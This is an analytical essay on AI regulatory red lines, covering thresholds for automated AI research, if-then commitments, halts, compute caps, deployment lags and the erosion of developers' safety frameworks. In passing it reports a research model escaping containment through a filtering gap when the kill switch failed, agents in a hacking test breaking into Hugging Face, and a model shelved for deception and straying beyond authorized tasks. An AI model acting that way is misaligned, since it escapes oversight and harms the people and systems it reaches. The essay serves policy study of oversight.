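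Twenty of the 25 people considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether regulatory red lines were a good idea. Almost all of them favoured transparency. Some argued that certain remedies could be worse than the problem. They also disagreed about how soon automation would come and whether it would lead to explosive growth. Academics were more sceptical than people at the companies.

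These disagreements help explain the split. A researcher who doubts that progress will run away has little reason to accept a burdensome response to a crossing, but may still want to know what companies are doing. Seventeen participants described a gradual path from coding tools to autonomous research, with no obvious point at which to draw a line. And 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research models for internal use. One participant called this a big risk factor "because there's just less information". Even if there were a clear line, outsiders could not tell that a company had crossed it without disclosure.

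The sample is small, and only about one in seven invitees took part. Ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, partly from a training programme for AI safety researchers, so the group may be more worried than the field overall. The interviews took place before the acceleration that METR measured, and some participants may have changed their minds since.

### Putting the line into law

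A legislature has to describe the line in words that a court can apply. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to do this in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They introduced the bill in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with at least one of the "precursor" traits it lists. The main criticism, made in Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), is that the bill would outlaw AI that already exists.

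Precursor traits serve the same purpose as an early-warning level, since a ban on superintelligence alone might take effect too late. But ordinary products may already have these traits in a weaker form, and a definition that names a trait without setting a threshold will tend to cover those products. The bill would also pause advanced AI development, so its sponsors may intend some of this reach. Sanders again urged a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December.

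In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) was a priority for the next Congress. The ban would leave most uses of AI alone, but its definition has the same difficulty. Read literally, it covers Claude's work on Anthropic's code, and arguably a tool that finds bugs in a training program. If it covered only research with no human involvement, a company could comply by keeping one employee to approve whatever the AI proposed.

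Some earlier proposals rely on human approval. Field and colleagues quote a statement by scientists meeting in Beijing that no AI system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". An inspector could check a company's records for approvals, which is easier than judging whether a model is as capable as a researcher. But an employee who approves hundreds of experiments a day provides little oversight, so the law would also have to specify what a reviewer must understand before signing.

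A legal limit on the rate of progress would not require legislators to define self-improvement, but it would be hard to enforce as a prohibition. In the worked example, the company could not have known it was over the limit until six months after the pace changed. Legislators could more fairly use the rate to trigger an investigation and reserve penalties for things a developer controls, such as letting an AI start a large training run without a person's consent.

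## What crossing a red line should trigger

Even if a company precisely defines a red line's quantity, threshold, measuring procedure and who judges the result, the line won't change what anyone does unless crossing it has a consequence. An investigation is one of the milder possible consequences.

The consequence also has to be credible, which depends on what a company would lose by ignoring it. Suppose a three-month halt would cost a developer $2 billion. California's maximum fine is only $1 million. The European maximum is 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion, but a company that sees an even chance of escaping detection would expect to pay only half of that. At those odds, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion to make halting cheaper. Companies also worry about their reputation and about losing staff, but a government that wants to be sure of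 a halt probably needs the power to order one.

### If-then commitments

Most frontier safety frameworks attach consequences to red lines through if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out the idea. A developer commits to having certain protections in place if a model gains a certain ability, and to delaying the model if they aren't. In Karnofsky's main example, the ability is walking a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the protection is that ordinary users have no easy way to get such help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* likewise requires safeguards once a model reaches the High or Critical level.

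Supporters say such commitments impose no burden until the ability arrives. They also say the commitments let people who disagree about when a dangerous model will arrive, whether next year or in 2045, agree now on what to do when it does.

The first claim is only roughly true, because testing costs money from the start and protections take time to build. In August 2026, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" when it had to secure its research systems against its own models. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. Developers must either pay for protections before the ability arrives or choose between stopping and continuing unprotected once it does.

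The second claim holds when people disagree only about timing. Suppose a halt would cost $10 billion. A sceptic who sees a 5% chance that a model will cross the line in the next five years expects the commitment to cost $500 million, while someone who puts the chance at 80% expects $8 billion. The sceptic can sign cheaply, but if a model crosses the line, the halt costs the full $10 billion, and the sceptic may want to reconsider. Many people, including the researchers interviewed about automated AI research, also disagree about the danger itself, and an if-then commitment doesn't resolve that disagreement.

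If-then commitments also depend on somebody noticing the crossing in time, which is difficult when tests are inconclusive or when measurements lag by months, as they do for the pace of research. Even if agreeing on the consequence beforehand achieves less than it seems to, it is better than negotiating after the model exists, when the developer has already paid for it and promised it to customers.

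### From a report to a halt

Reporting is the least burdensome response. The developer spends some staff time telling a regulator about the crossing, and officials get a warning, but nobody has to stop doing anything. Stronger security is a greater burden because it takes up computing power and slows researchers down. It is meant to keep thieves from copying the model and to keep the model from reaching systems it shouldn't. If the developer restricts release, it gives up some sales. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. Such limits also keep the features from defenders who could have used them to find flaws in their own systems.

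The remaining responses slow development itself. A developer can delay using a finished model in its own research, cap the computing power it uses to make models more capable while continuing to sell its existing models, or halt training.

This order is approximate, since a nine-month delay in internal use could easily be a greater burden than a two-week halt. The response also has to suit the danger. Restricted release keeps a model's hacking skills away from criminals, but it does nothing about a model whose main danger is that it speeds up its own developer's research. If the company keeps such a model for itself, the restriction may even be exactly what people are worried about.

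### Too early or too late

A red line set too early blocks useful work, while one set too late fails to prevent the danger. Suppose experts think a certain danger begins somewhere between 160 and 200 on a capability index, with every value equally likely, and the best models gain 10 points a year. A halt at 160 would never come too late, but it would block an average of two years of harmless progress. A halt at 190 would block much less, but there would be a 75% chance that the danger had already begun.

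Officials can ease the dilemma by attaching less burdensome responses to low values and more burdensome ones to high values. They might require stronger security at 160 and restricted release at 170, because a mistake there would do relatively little harm. They would still have to choose a value for the halt, but by then they would know more about where the danger begins.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discusses when to slow AI development in *How to pace the US frontier*, written shortly after the July open letter from AI company employees. Its members were confident that the government should slow development aggressively once companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than give up AI. They disagreed about whether to start immediately. Starting early mostly adds time before that point and adds less time afterwards, when they expect the greatest danger.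 But if the government waits, it may change its mind, or models may reach a more dangerous milestone before everyone agrees that they have reached the first.

They all favoured trying a moderate slowdown immediately. This seems sensible even for someone who doubts their forecasts, because officials would otherwise have to enforce a very large restriction without having practised on a small one.

### Overhang

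A halt in training can also lose much of its effect if researchers keep finding better methods and companies keep buying chips in the meantime, because this creates an overhang that the next training run can use.

Suppose the best model scores 180 and research normally adds 15 points a year. Companies then stop training new models for a year, while research continues at full speed. When the halt ends, they take two months to train a model with all the new methods, and it scores about 195. Without the halt, models would have reached 185 after 4 months and 195 after 12. With it, they reach both scores after 14 months, so the halt delays 185 by ten months but 195 by only two.

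The 15-point jump is itself dangerous because nobody has had a model at 185 or 190 to study. It is also larger than the 13-point buffer in the earlier example, so a model could pass both the warning level and the red line in one step.

The example probably exaggerates the problem, because researchers learn a lot from large training runs and would make slower progress without them. Safety researchers could also use the year productively. But the danger grows with the length of the agreement. The AI Futures Project describes unused computing power under an international agreement as "dry tinder", because countries could use all of it for AI development if the agreement collapsed. Governments could reduce the jump by raising the limit in small steps and testing models at each one. They could also restrict research, not just training.

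### Limiting research compute

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their computing power on making AI more capable, starting in January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would add a year before an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in which AI improves AI. In their example of a company without a cap, 64% goes to such work, so the cap would cut that share by more than three-quarters. Companies could use the rest of their computing power to serve customers or do safety research. They would regularly publish how they divided it, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

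A capability cap works only if testers can find out what a model can do. A compute cap doesn't depend on such tests. It also slows the search for better methods, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a smaller overhang in methods builds up. But companies would still have the chips, and could move them from serving customers back to research as soon as the cap ended. The AI Futures Project also thinks a compute cap offers some protection against abuse, because a government can't easily single out a company it dislikes when the same percentage applies to every company.

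The main objection is that it is hard to define what counts as making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean admit they have no crisp definition, and much research improves both safety and capability. A company could label a project as safety work, or pay another firm to generate its training data. In a longer version of the proposal, they argue that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%.

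A percentage also becomes less strict as companies buy more chips. If a company's total computing power doubles every year, 15% of it will match today's 64% after about two years. The AI Futures Project points out that a constant percentage provides most of its delay while models are still relatively weak, although a slowdown would be more valuable later. Larsen and Dean themselves think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to arrange something more durable.

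### Making new models wait

Under a deployment lag, a company can train and sell a new model but may not use it for AI research until a waiting period has passed. The AI Futures Project suggested nine months. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait for each model that "advances the frontier".

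A lag has more effect the faster models improve. If a company finishes a model every six months, a three-month lag means its researchers work with the previous model half the time. If it finishes one every month, they are always three generations behind. A sceptic who thinks AI won't greatly speed up AI research should therefore expect the lag to be a small burden, even after it takes effect. This makes a lag a better basis for agreement than a halt, which would burden sceptics as much as everyone else once it began.

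A lag could also let the public use a model before it helps build its successors, and it would delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research. But auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research. Safety researchers would lose their best tools unless the rule exempted them, and an exemption would give companies a loophole. Amodei's version applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so somebody would also have to define "significantly", and a company could try to advance in steps too small to qualify.

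In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for several of these measures. The table adds the estimate for the compute cap.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run postponed by six weeks | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day lag | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
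| 60- to 90-day lag | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5–5 months for white-collar work |
| 15% compute cap | About a year for an intelligence explosion |

These figures come from one group that wants a slowdown, and they depend heavily on its assumptions about how AI speeds up research. The estimate for the longer lag also assumes that companies apply the lag to every small improvement from January 2027, an assumption Lifland calls generous. The figures are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

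### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on advanced models in the second half of 2026, for several different reasons.

| When | What the company did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls | A prior capability threshold |
| August | OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August | A security incident and, in part, the same threshold |
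| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models | An escape from containment |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |
| November to January | Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model | The company's own judgement |

The first success for a capability threshold is also the clearest. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for its Astra model. It tightened security, extended monitoring and paused the activities that fell short. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. OpenAI had written the threshold well before it had such a model, and it acted without waiting for proof that Astra had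 reached it.

But OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, and it judged its own compliance. On 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, it confirmed the Critical level and, in the same post, judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. The company had strengthened those safeguards. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the framework, though, no outsider had to agree that 91.5% was enough, and OpenAI's leaders can reject even their internal safety group's advice.

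The two-week pause is harder to classify. In August, OpenAI linked its general slowdown both to the threshold and to an incident in which AI agents running one of its hacking tests broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, it said the two-week pause had followed the incident, which did not involve Astra.

The September pause followed a containment failure, not the crossing of a capability threshold. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model had found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. Any red line that triggers a halt depends on the developer being able to carry it out. In November, OpenAI said that a central system could now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

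OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. The standards OpenAI applied concerned the model's behavior rather than its capabilities.

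No threshold or incident prompted Anthropic's delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The estimate of two to three days is consistent with this, since one company can lose much of its lead without greatly changing when dangerous AI arrives. Research continued, so much of the lost time could be made up later. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, so the better test of the delay is whether Anthropic does both by January.

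Capability thresholds prompted only some of these decisions. A law that allowed a halt only after a model crossed a capability threshold would not have allowed one after the September escape, so the law should cover serious incidents too. Judgement is more flexible, but outsiders can't rely on it. Anthropic didn't have to delay its model, and nobody can hold it to the same standard next time.

### Proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic

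On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that such limits are necessary to preserve human control. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow.

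The two executives want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they don't give a figure. They suggest perplexity as a shared measure, although it doesn't compare a model with a person. They don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that refused. The missing penalty seems the most serious gap. They argue that companies need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind, and say that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Without a penalty, a cautious company that followed the rule would still lose ground to a reckless one that ignored it.

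*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same day, argues for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace frontier development. The government could use a defined administrative process to block a release, or even internal training, that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". This would supply the judge and the enforceable consequence that OpenAI's proposal lacks. But the "unacceptable risk" standard doesn't specify a level of ability, so officials would still have to decide what level justified a block.

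Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects disputes over its use. He would rather rely on a compute cap than on blocking models at capability thresholds. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points but doubts that careful management alone can make the risks acceptable.

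Amodei and Lifland disagree most about whether to halt AI development. Amodei calls stopping or pausing it "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, while Amodei appears to think a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small.

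The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. A national law could therefore impose a short halt without giving up the American lead. If safety research took longer than about a year, the government would have to accept losing the lead, reach an agreement with China or let the companies resume before the research was finished.

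## How red lines erode

A red line erodes when changes to its wording, measurement, interpretation or consequence weaken it. For example, a company can promise to halt at a certain line and then withdraw the promise before any model reaches it. A compute threshold can also weaken without any change to its text, because training becomes more efficient. Most of the known cases come from developers' own frameworks, which companies can rewrite much faster than legislators can amend a law.

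### Five routes

The simplest way to erode a red line is to rewrite its threshold. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research covered models that substantially sped up progress, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020–2024. Stelling and colleagues document that in September the company removed the factor and the years and kept only "historical rates". An evaluator could have checked the earlier version against a graph of progress, but would have to guess which years the company had in mind before checking the later one.

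A company can also put off defining a threshold. Anthropic originally promised to have tests ready for the next level of danger by the time it built models at the current level. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic withdrew that promise in March 2025 because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

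Sometimes a developer keeps the wording of a red line but changes how it interprets it. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it decided against "a very literal reading" of a weapons threshold that Claude Mythos Preview would otherwise have crossed. Vague wording makes reinterpretation easier, as it did when small chemical attacks followed Obama's warning to Syria.

xAI weakened a consequence in August 2025. Its February draft had committed the company to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, but in the August version it wrote "we may notify". It can now stay silent in such an emergency without breaking its own policy.

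Finally, a developer can make its red line depend on what rivals do. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. According to GovAI, the company widened this exception in October 2024 to cover any case in which another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

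### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic made its largest changes in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | 2023: "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind | No promise to pause alone |
| Cyberattacks | 2025: possibly serious, but the threshold and safeguards "are not clear at present" | No category |
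| AI research | 2025: the model could "fully automate" the work of an entry-level remote researcher | The model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Security against state attackers | Required at a later safety level | Recommended for the whole industry |

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but dropped its promise to pause if it could not build the next ones in time. PC Gamer quotes the pause wording in full, including Anthropic's remark that its system "implicitly" required the pause. GovAI adds that the exception for rivals had always made the promise conditional, but that many people took it as binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

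Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead in highly capable models but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, in which case it will hold its own models back until it can make the argument too.

GovAI points out that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could loosen them if rivals were lax. Now it starts from weaker ones and tightens them if rivals are careful or far behind. The difference matters most when Anthropic has little information about its rivals, because missing evidence used to leave the strict safeguards in place and now leaves the weaker ones. Suppose four rivals have highly capable models, and for each one Anthropic has a 70% chance of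 finding strong evidence that it is careful. If these chances are independent, Anthropic will find such evidence about all four only 24% of the time.

The cyber category had never been a formal threshold. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic described the attacks that worried it, such as hidden intrusions into many networks, and said it was still assessing them. Anterola and colleagues note that the company then dropped the category "without resolving the deferral". Anthropic gave no explanation, but GovAI suggests it may have judged such attacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model that completed most of its attempts at the simulated network attack.

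On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company liked. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later, the company replaced the threshold with a higher one and turned that obligation into a recommendation for the industry. Some of the analysis has continued, as Anthropic did publish a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 and now issues regular risk reports.

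On 2 April, Anthropic clarified that the new threshold meant doubling the pace of overall AI progress, not researchers' productivity. It said the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance. But in the staff poll the month before, the median respondent had reported about four times their usual output with Mythos Preview, so if the threshold had meant doubling productivity, Anthropic might already have crossed it.

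### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as a danger. A model was at the Critical level if its content was "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action" against their own interests. When OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, it removed the category because it did not think persuasion fitted its definition of severe harm. It planned to deal with persuasion through rules on how its models behave, a ban on using them for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

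OpenAI rated GPT-4o borderline Medium for persuasion in August 2024. Its 2023 framework barred it from releasing a model that was still rated High after mitigation. OpenAI's models were therefore one level below the limit when it dropped the persuasion category.

Fortune (2025) offers some support for the change, citing research in which chatbots persuaded people to question conspiracy theories, so persuasive ability is not always dangerous. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz rejects OpenAI's reasoning. He accepts that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but thinks OpenAI should still track it. OpenAI's argument seems reasonable for ordinary persuasion but is much weaker for the Critical level, because a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests could surely cause severe harm.

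In the same revision, OpenAI added a clause under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also stay more protective than the other developer. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among the clause's critics.

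These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's 2024 exception, but they still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 60%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 65% and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that the overall risk had hardly changed, since attackers could already use the rival's model. OpenAI itself would judge whether it met the conditions. It does not appear to have used the clause so far.

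OpenAI announced another rewrite of its framework on 18 August 2026, 11 days after saying it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It said it wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. OpenAI had good reason to revise it. According to Constantin, the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what that model could do. Since then it has made monitoring compulsory for more of its training and testing. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to "codify these practices". Until it publishes the new text, outsiders can't tell whether it will keep the threshold that Astra may have crossed.

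### The developers' case

Developers give three main reasons for loosening a red line. One is that they have learned more since setting it. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards once a model could survive and copy itself without human help. A year later, the company concluded that the abilities it had described did not justify those safeguards, so under the revised policy, reaching that level only prompted more testing and preparation. The company also tightened the policy in the same revision by adding its first threshold for AI research.

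Red lines have also eroded because their thresholds turned out to be badly worded. Anthropic found them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". When quick biology tests could no longer show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the company supported a long laboratory trial, but those results were ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished. Anthropic had hoped that a crossing would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the ambiguous evidence persuaded few people.

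The third reason is that a developer achieves little by stopping alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Some of the strictest safeguards may also be impossible for a single company. Anthropic cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have redefined its higher levels to make compliance easy, but thought it more honest to change the policy openly.

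GovAI largely accepts this argument. If crossing a threshold triggers a ruinous response, a company has a strong reason to deny having crossed it, so a more modest promise may produce more truthful reports.

These reasons don't all justify the same changes. A company that finds a threshold ambiguous can replace it with a clear one set at the same level of danger or lower. The argument about competitors is also partly circular, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI make similar points about relying on others, so each company can cite the rest as its reason for not going first.

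### The critics' case

A member of Anthropic's board defended version 3.0 as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, though, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will beg them to untie him once he hears the Sirens. A red line is likewise meant to bind a company when its promise becomes hard to keep, so a company that drops the promise for that reason defeats its purpose.

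Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything. GovAI was less alarmed, partly because it had never expected Anthropic to pause. But it worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new risk reports. It also argued that a real pause could have shown governments how serious the danger was.

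On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop the unilateral pause. By their own count, more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

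The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. The statement is better evidence of lost trust than of support for any particular red line. The lost trust still does practical harm, because a voluntary promise restrains competitors only if they believe it.

### Normalisation of deviance

A company can loosen its rules even if it still cares about safety. One way this happens is through what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a warning sign as normal because nothing terrible has followed from it. She describes the process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people.

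In the Challenger accident, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed the joints, and the design assumed that gas would never damage them. In November 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found damage to a ring. They studied it, judged the risk acceptable and kept flying. Each time they found more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. In July 1985 NASA formally restricted launches because of the problem, but a manager waived the restriction before every flight that followed. The night before the accident, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in such cold weather, and their own managers overruled them.

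The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found an example of this reasoning. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. But the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion showed that engineers did not understand the joint.

The shuttle's record was also less reassuring than it seemed. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. After 24 successes, the true risk of losing a shuttle could still have been as high as 12% per flight, at 95% confidence.

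Vaughan found that most of the people involved had followed NASA's procedures and believed they were acting safely, so rules against dishonesty would not have stopped them. The same could happen at an AI company. A model passes a test that once served as a warning, experts explain why this is less alarming than it sounds, the company releases the model, and no disaster follows. The next model has to look more dangerous than the last one to cause concern.

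Small changes also add up. If each of five revisions keeps 90% of the protection in the previous version, the fifth keeps only 59% of the original. Reviewers should therefore compare every new version with the original as well as the previous one.

Normalisation explains Anthropic's "very literal reading" better than it explains the end of the pause promise, which the company chose deliberately and defended in public. NASA's engineers could also recover the boosters and measure the damage, whereas an AI developer may never find out if its model has given someone dangerous help.

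### Erosion or correction?

Developers sometimes need to correct a threshold, so a useful test has to separate correction from erosion. A reviewer can first check whether the change lowers protection. If it does, the reviewer can then check whether a model was already near the line, whether the developer published a specific reason, and whether anyone outside the company approved the change.

| Change | Timing | Protection | Published reason |
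|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025 | Models one level below the limit on release | Lower | Yes |
| Anthropic narrows its security standard, May 2025 | Eight days before first using it | Lower | Yes, in detail |
| Google DeepMind drops "2x", September 2025 | Unclear | Less definite | No |
| Anthropic drops its pause promise, February 2026 | Before reaching the higher levels | Lower | Yes, in detail |
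| Anthropic drops the cyber category, February 2026 | Weeks before announcing Mythos Preview | No future threshold | No |
| Anthropic replaces its AI research threshold, February 2026 | Two weeks after struggling to rule it out | Lower | Only in general terms |
| Anthropic's trust gains powers over reviewers, April 2026 | Not tied to a model | Higher | Yes |
| OpenAI applies its Critical cyber level, August 2026 | Model at the line | Higher | Yes |

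None of the changes that lowered protection appears to have had independent approval. Anthropic's board approves each revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust helps choose the board, and its members hold no shares in the company, but it cannot veto a revision.

Anthropic's replacement of its AI research threshold is the clearest case of erosion, because the company raised the line just as it was becoming unable to show that its models were below it. Google DeepMind's change may have been harmless, but outsiders cannot tell because the company did not publish a reason. Stelling and colleagues recommend change logs to explain such changes, and cite Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 as proof that companies can provide them.

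Anthropic's security change of May 2025 looks more like a correction than an erosion, even though the company was about to have to meet the standard it relaxed. It stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. It explained that the danger it had in mind required many people to have an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through an employee stealing the model files. Outsiders can examine that argument and disagree with it, but the timing would have made an independent reviewer especially useful.

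The pause promise shows a weakness in the question about timing. Anthropic changed its policy before reaching the higher levels and regards this as a point in its favour. But a company that expects a red line to be expensive has a strong incentive to move it before reaching it. A large loss of protection should therefore count as erosion even when the change comes early. By this test, dropping the promise was erosion, even though Anthropic was open about it and may have been right that pausing alone would achieve little.

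The Astra case shows that a red line can hold. OpenAI applied wording it had settled more than 15 months earlier, although it could have waited for firmer evidence or argued for a narrower reading. The planned rewrite will be another test, because OpenAI is now revising the line after a model has crossed it.

Anthropic also made its policy stricter in April 2026 by giving its trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

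### Making lines harder to loosen

A notice period would give critics time to object before a change takes effect. California requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. By then, the company may already have released a model under the new rules. A law could instead require 60 days' notice before any loosening, and let companies tighten their policies at once. However, a mistaken threshold would then hold back a harmless model for two months.

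Such a law would also have to cover the right document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's official framework under California law and overlaps with its better-known Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. A company could therefore weaken its better-known promises without changing the text the law protects.

Requiring outside approval is stronger than requiring notice, because the outside party can refuse. The US Clean Water Act offers a model. Since 1987, it has generally barred regulators from renewing a factory's permit with looser pollution limits. The exceptions include technical mistakes in the old permit and new information that would have justified a looser limit at the time, but a revised test method doesn't count as new information. Two of the developers' reasons, better knowledge and bad drafting,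 would fit these exceptions fairly well, but there is no exception for a competitor's pollution.

The approving body would need enough expertise to recognise a weak argument and enough independence to resist a government that wants its companies to win. It would also need a legal basis, because if the approval rule existed only in a company's own policy, the board could delete it along with the threshold.

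To keep companies from putting off a threshold indefinitely, a policy could tighten automatically, with a default that takes effect if the company hasn't defined its own threshold by a certain date. If version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had made OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks the default from the end of 2025, Anthropic would have had a cyber threshold before Mythos Preview. Companies might then stop listing dangers they don't yet understand, since every entry could become an obligation. Regulators could prevent this by choosing the list themselves.

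It is safer to put an expiry date on an exception to a red line than on the line itself. A red line with an expiry date disappears if nobody acts. For example, the United States banned many semi-automatic rifles in 1994 for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. When an exception expires, the original line returns by default. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards because of a rival's release, the change could lapse after six months unless an outside reviewer confirmed that the rival's system was still available and still poorly protected.
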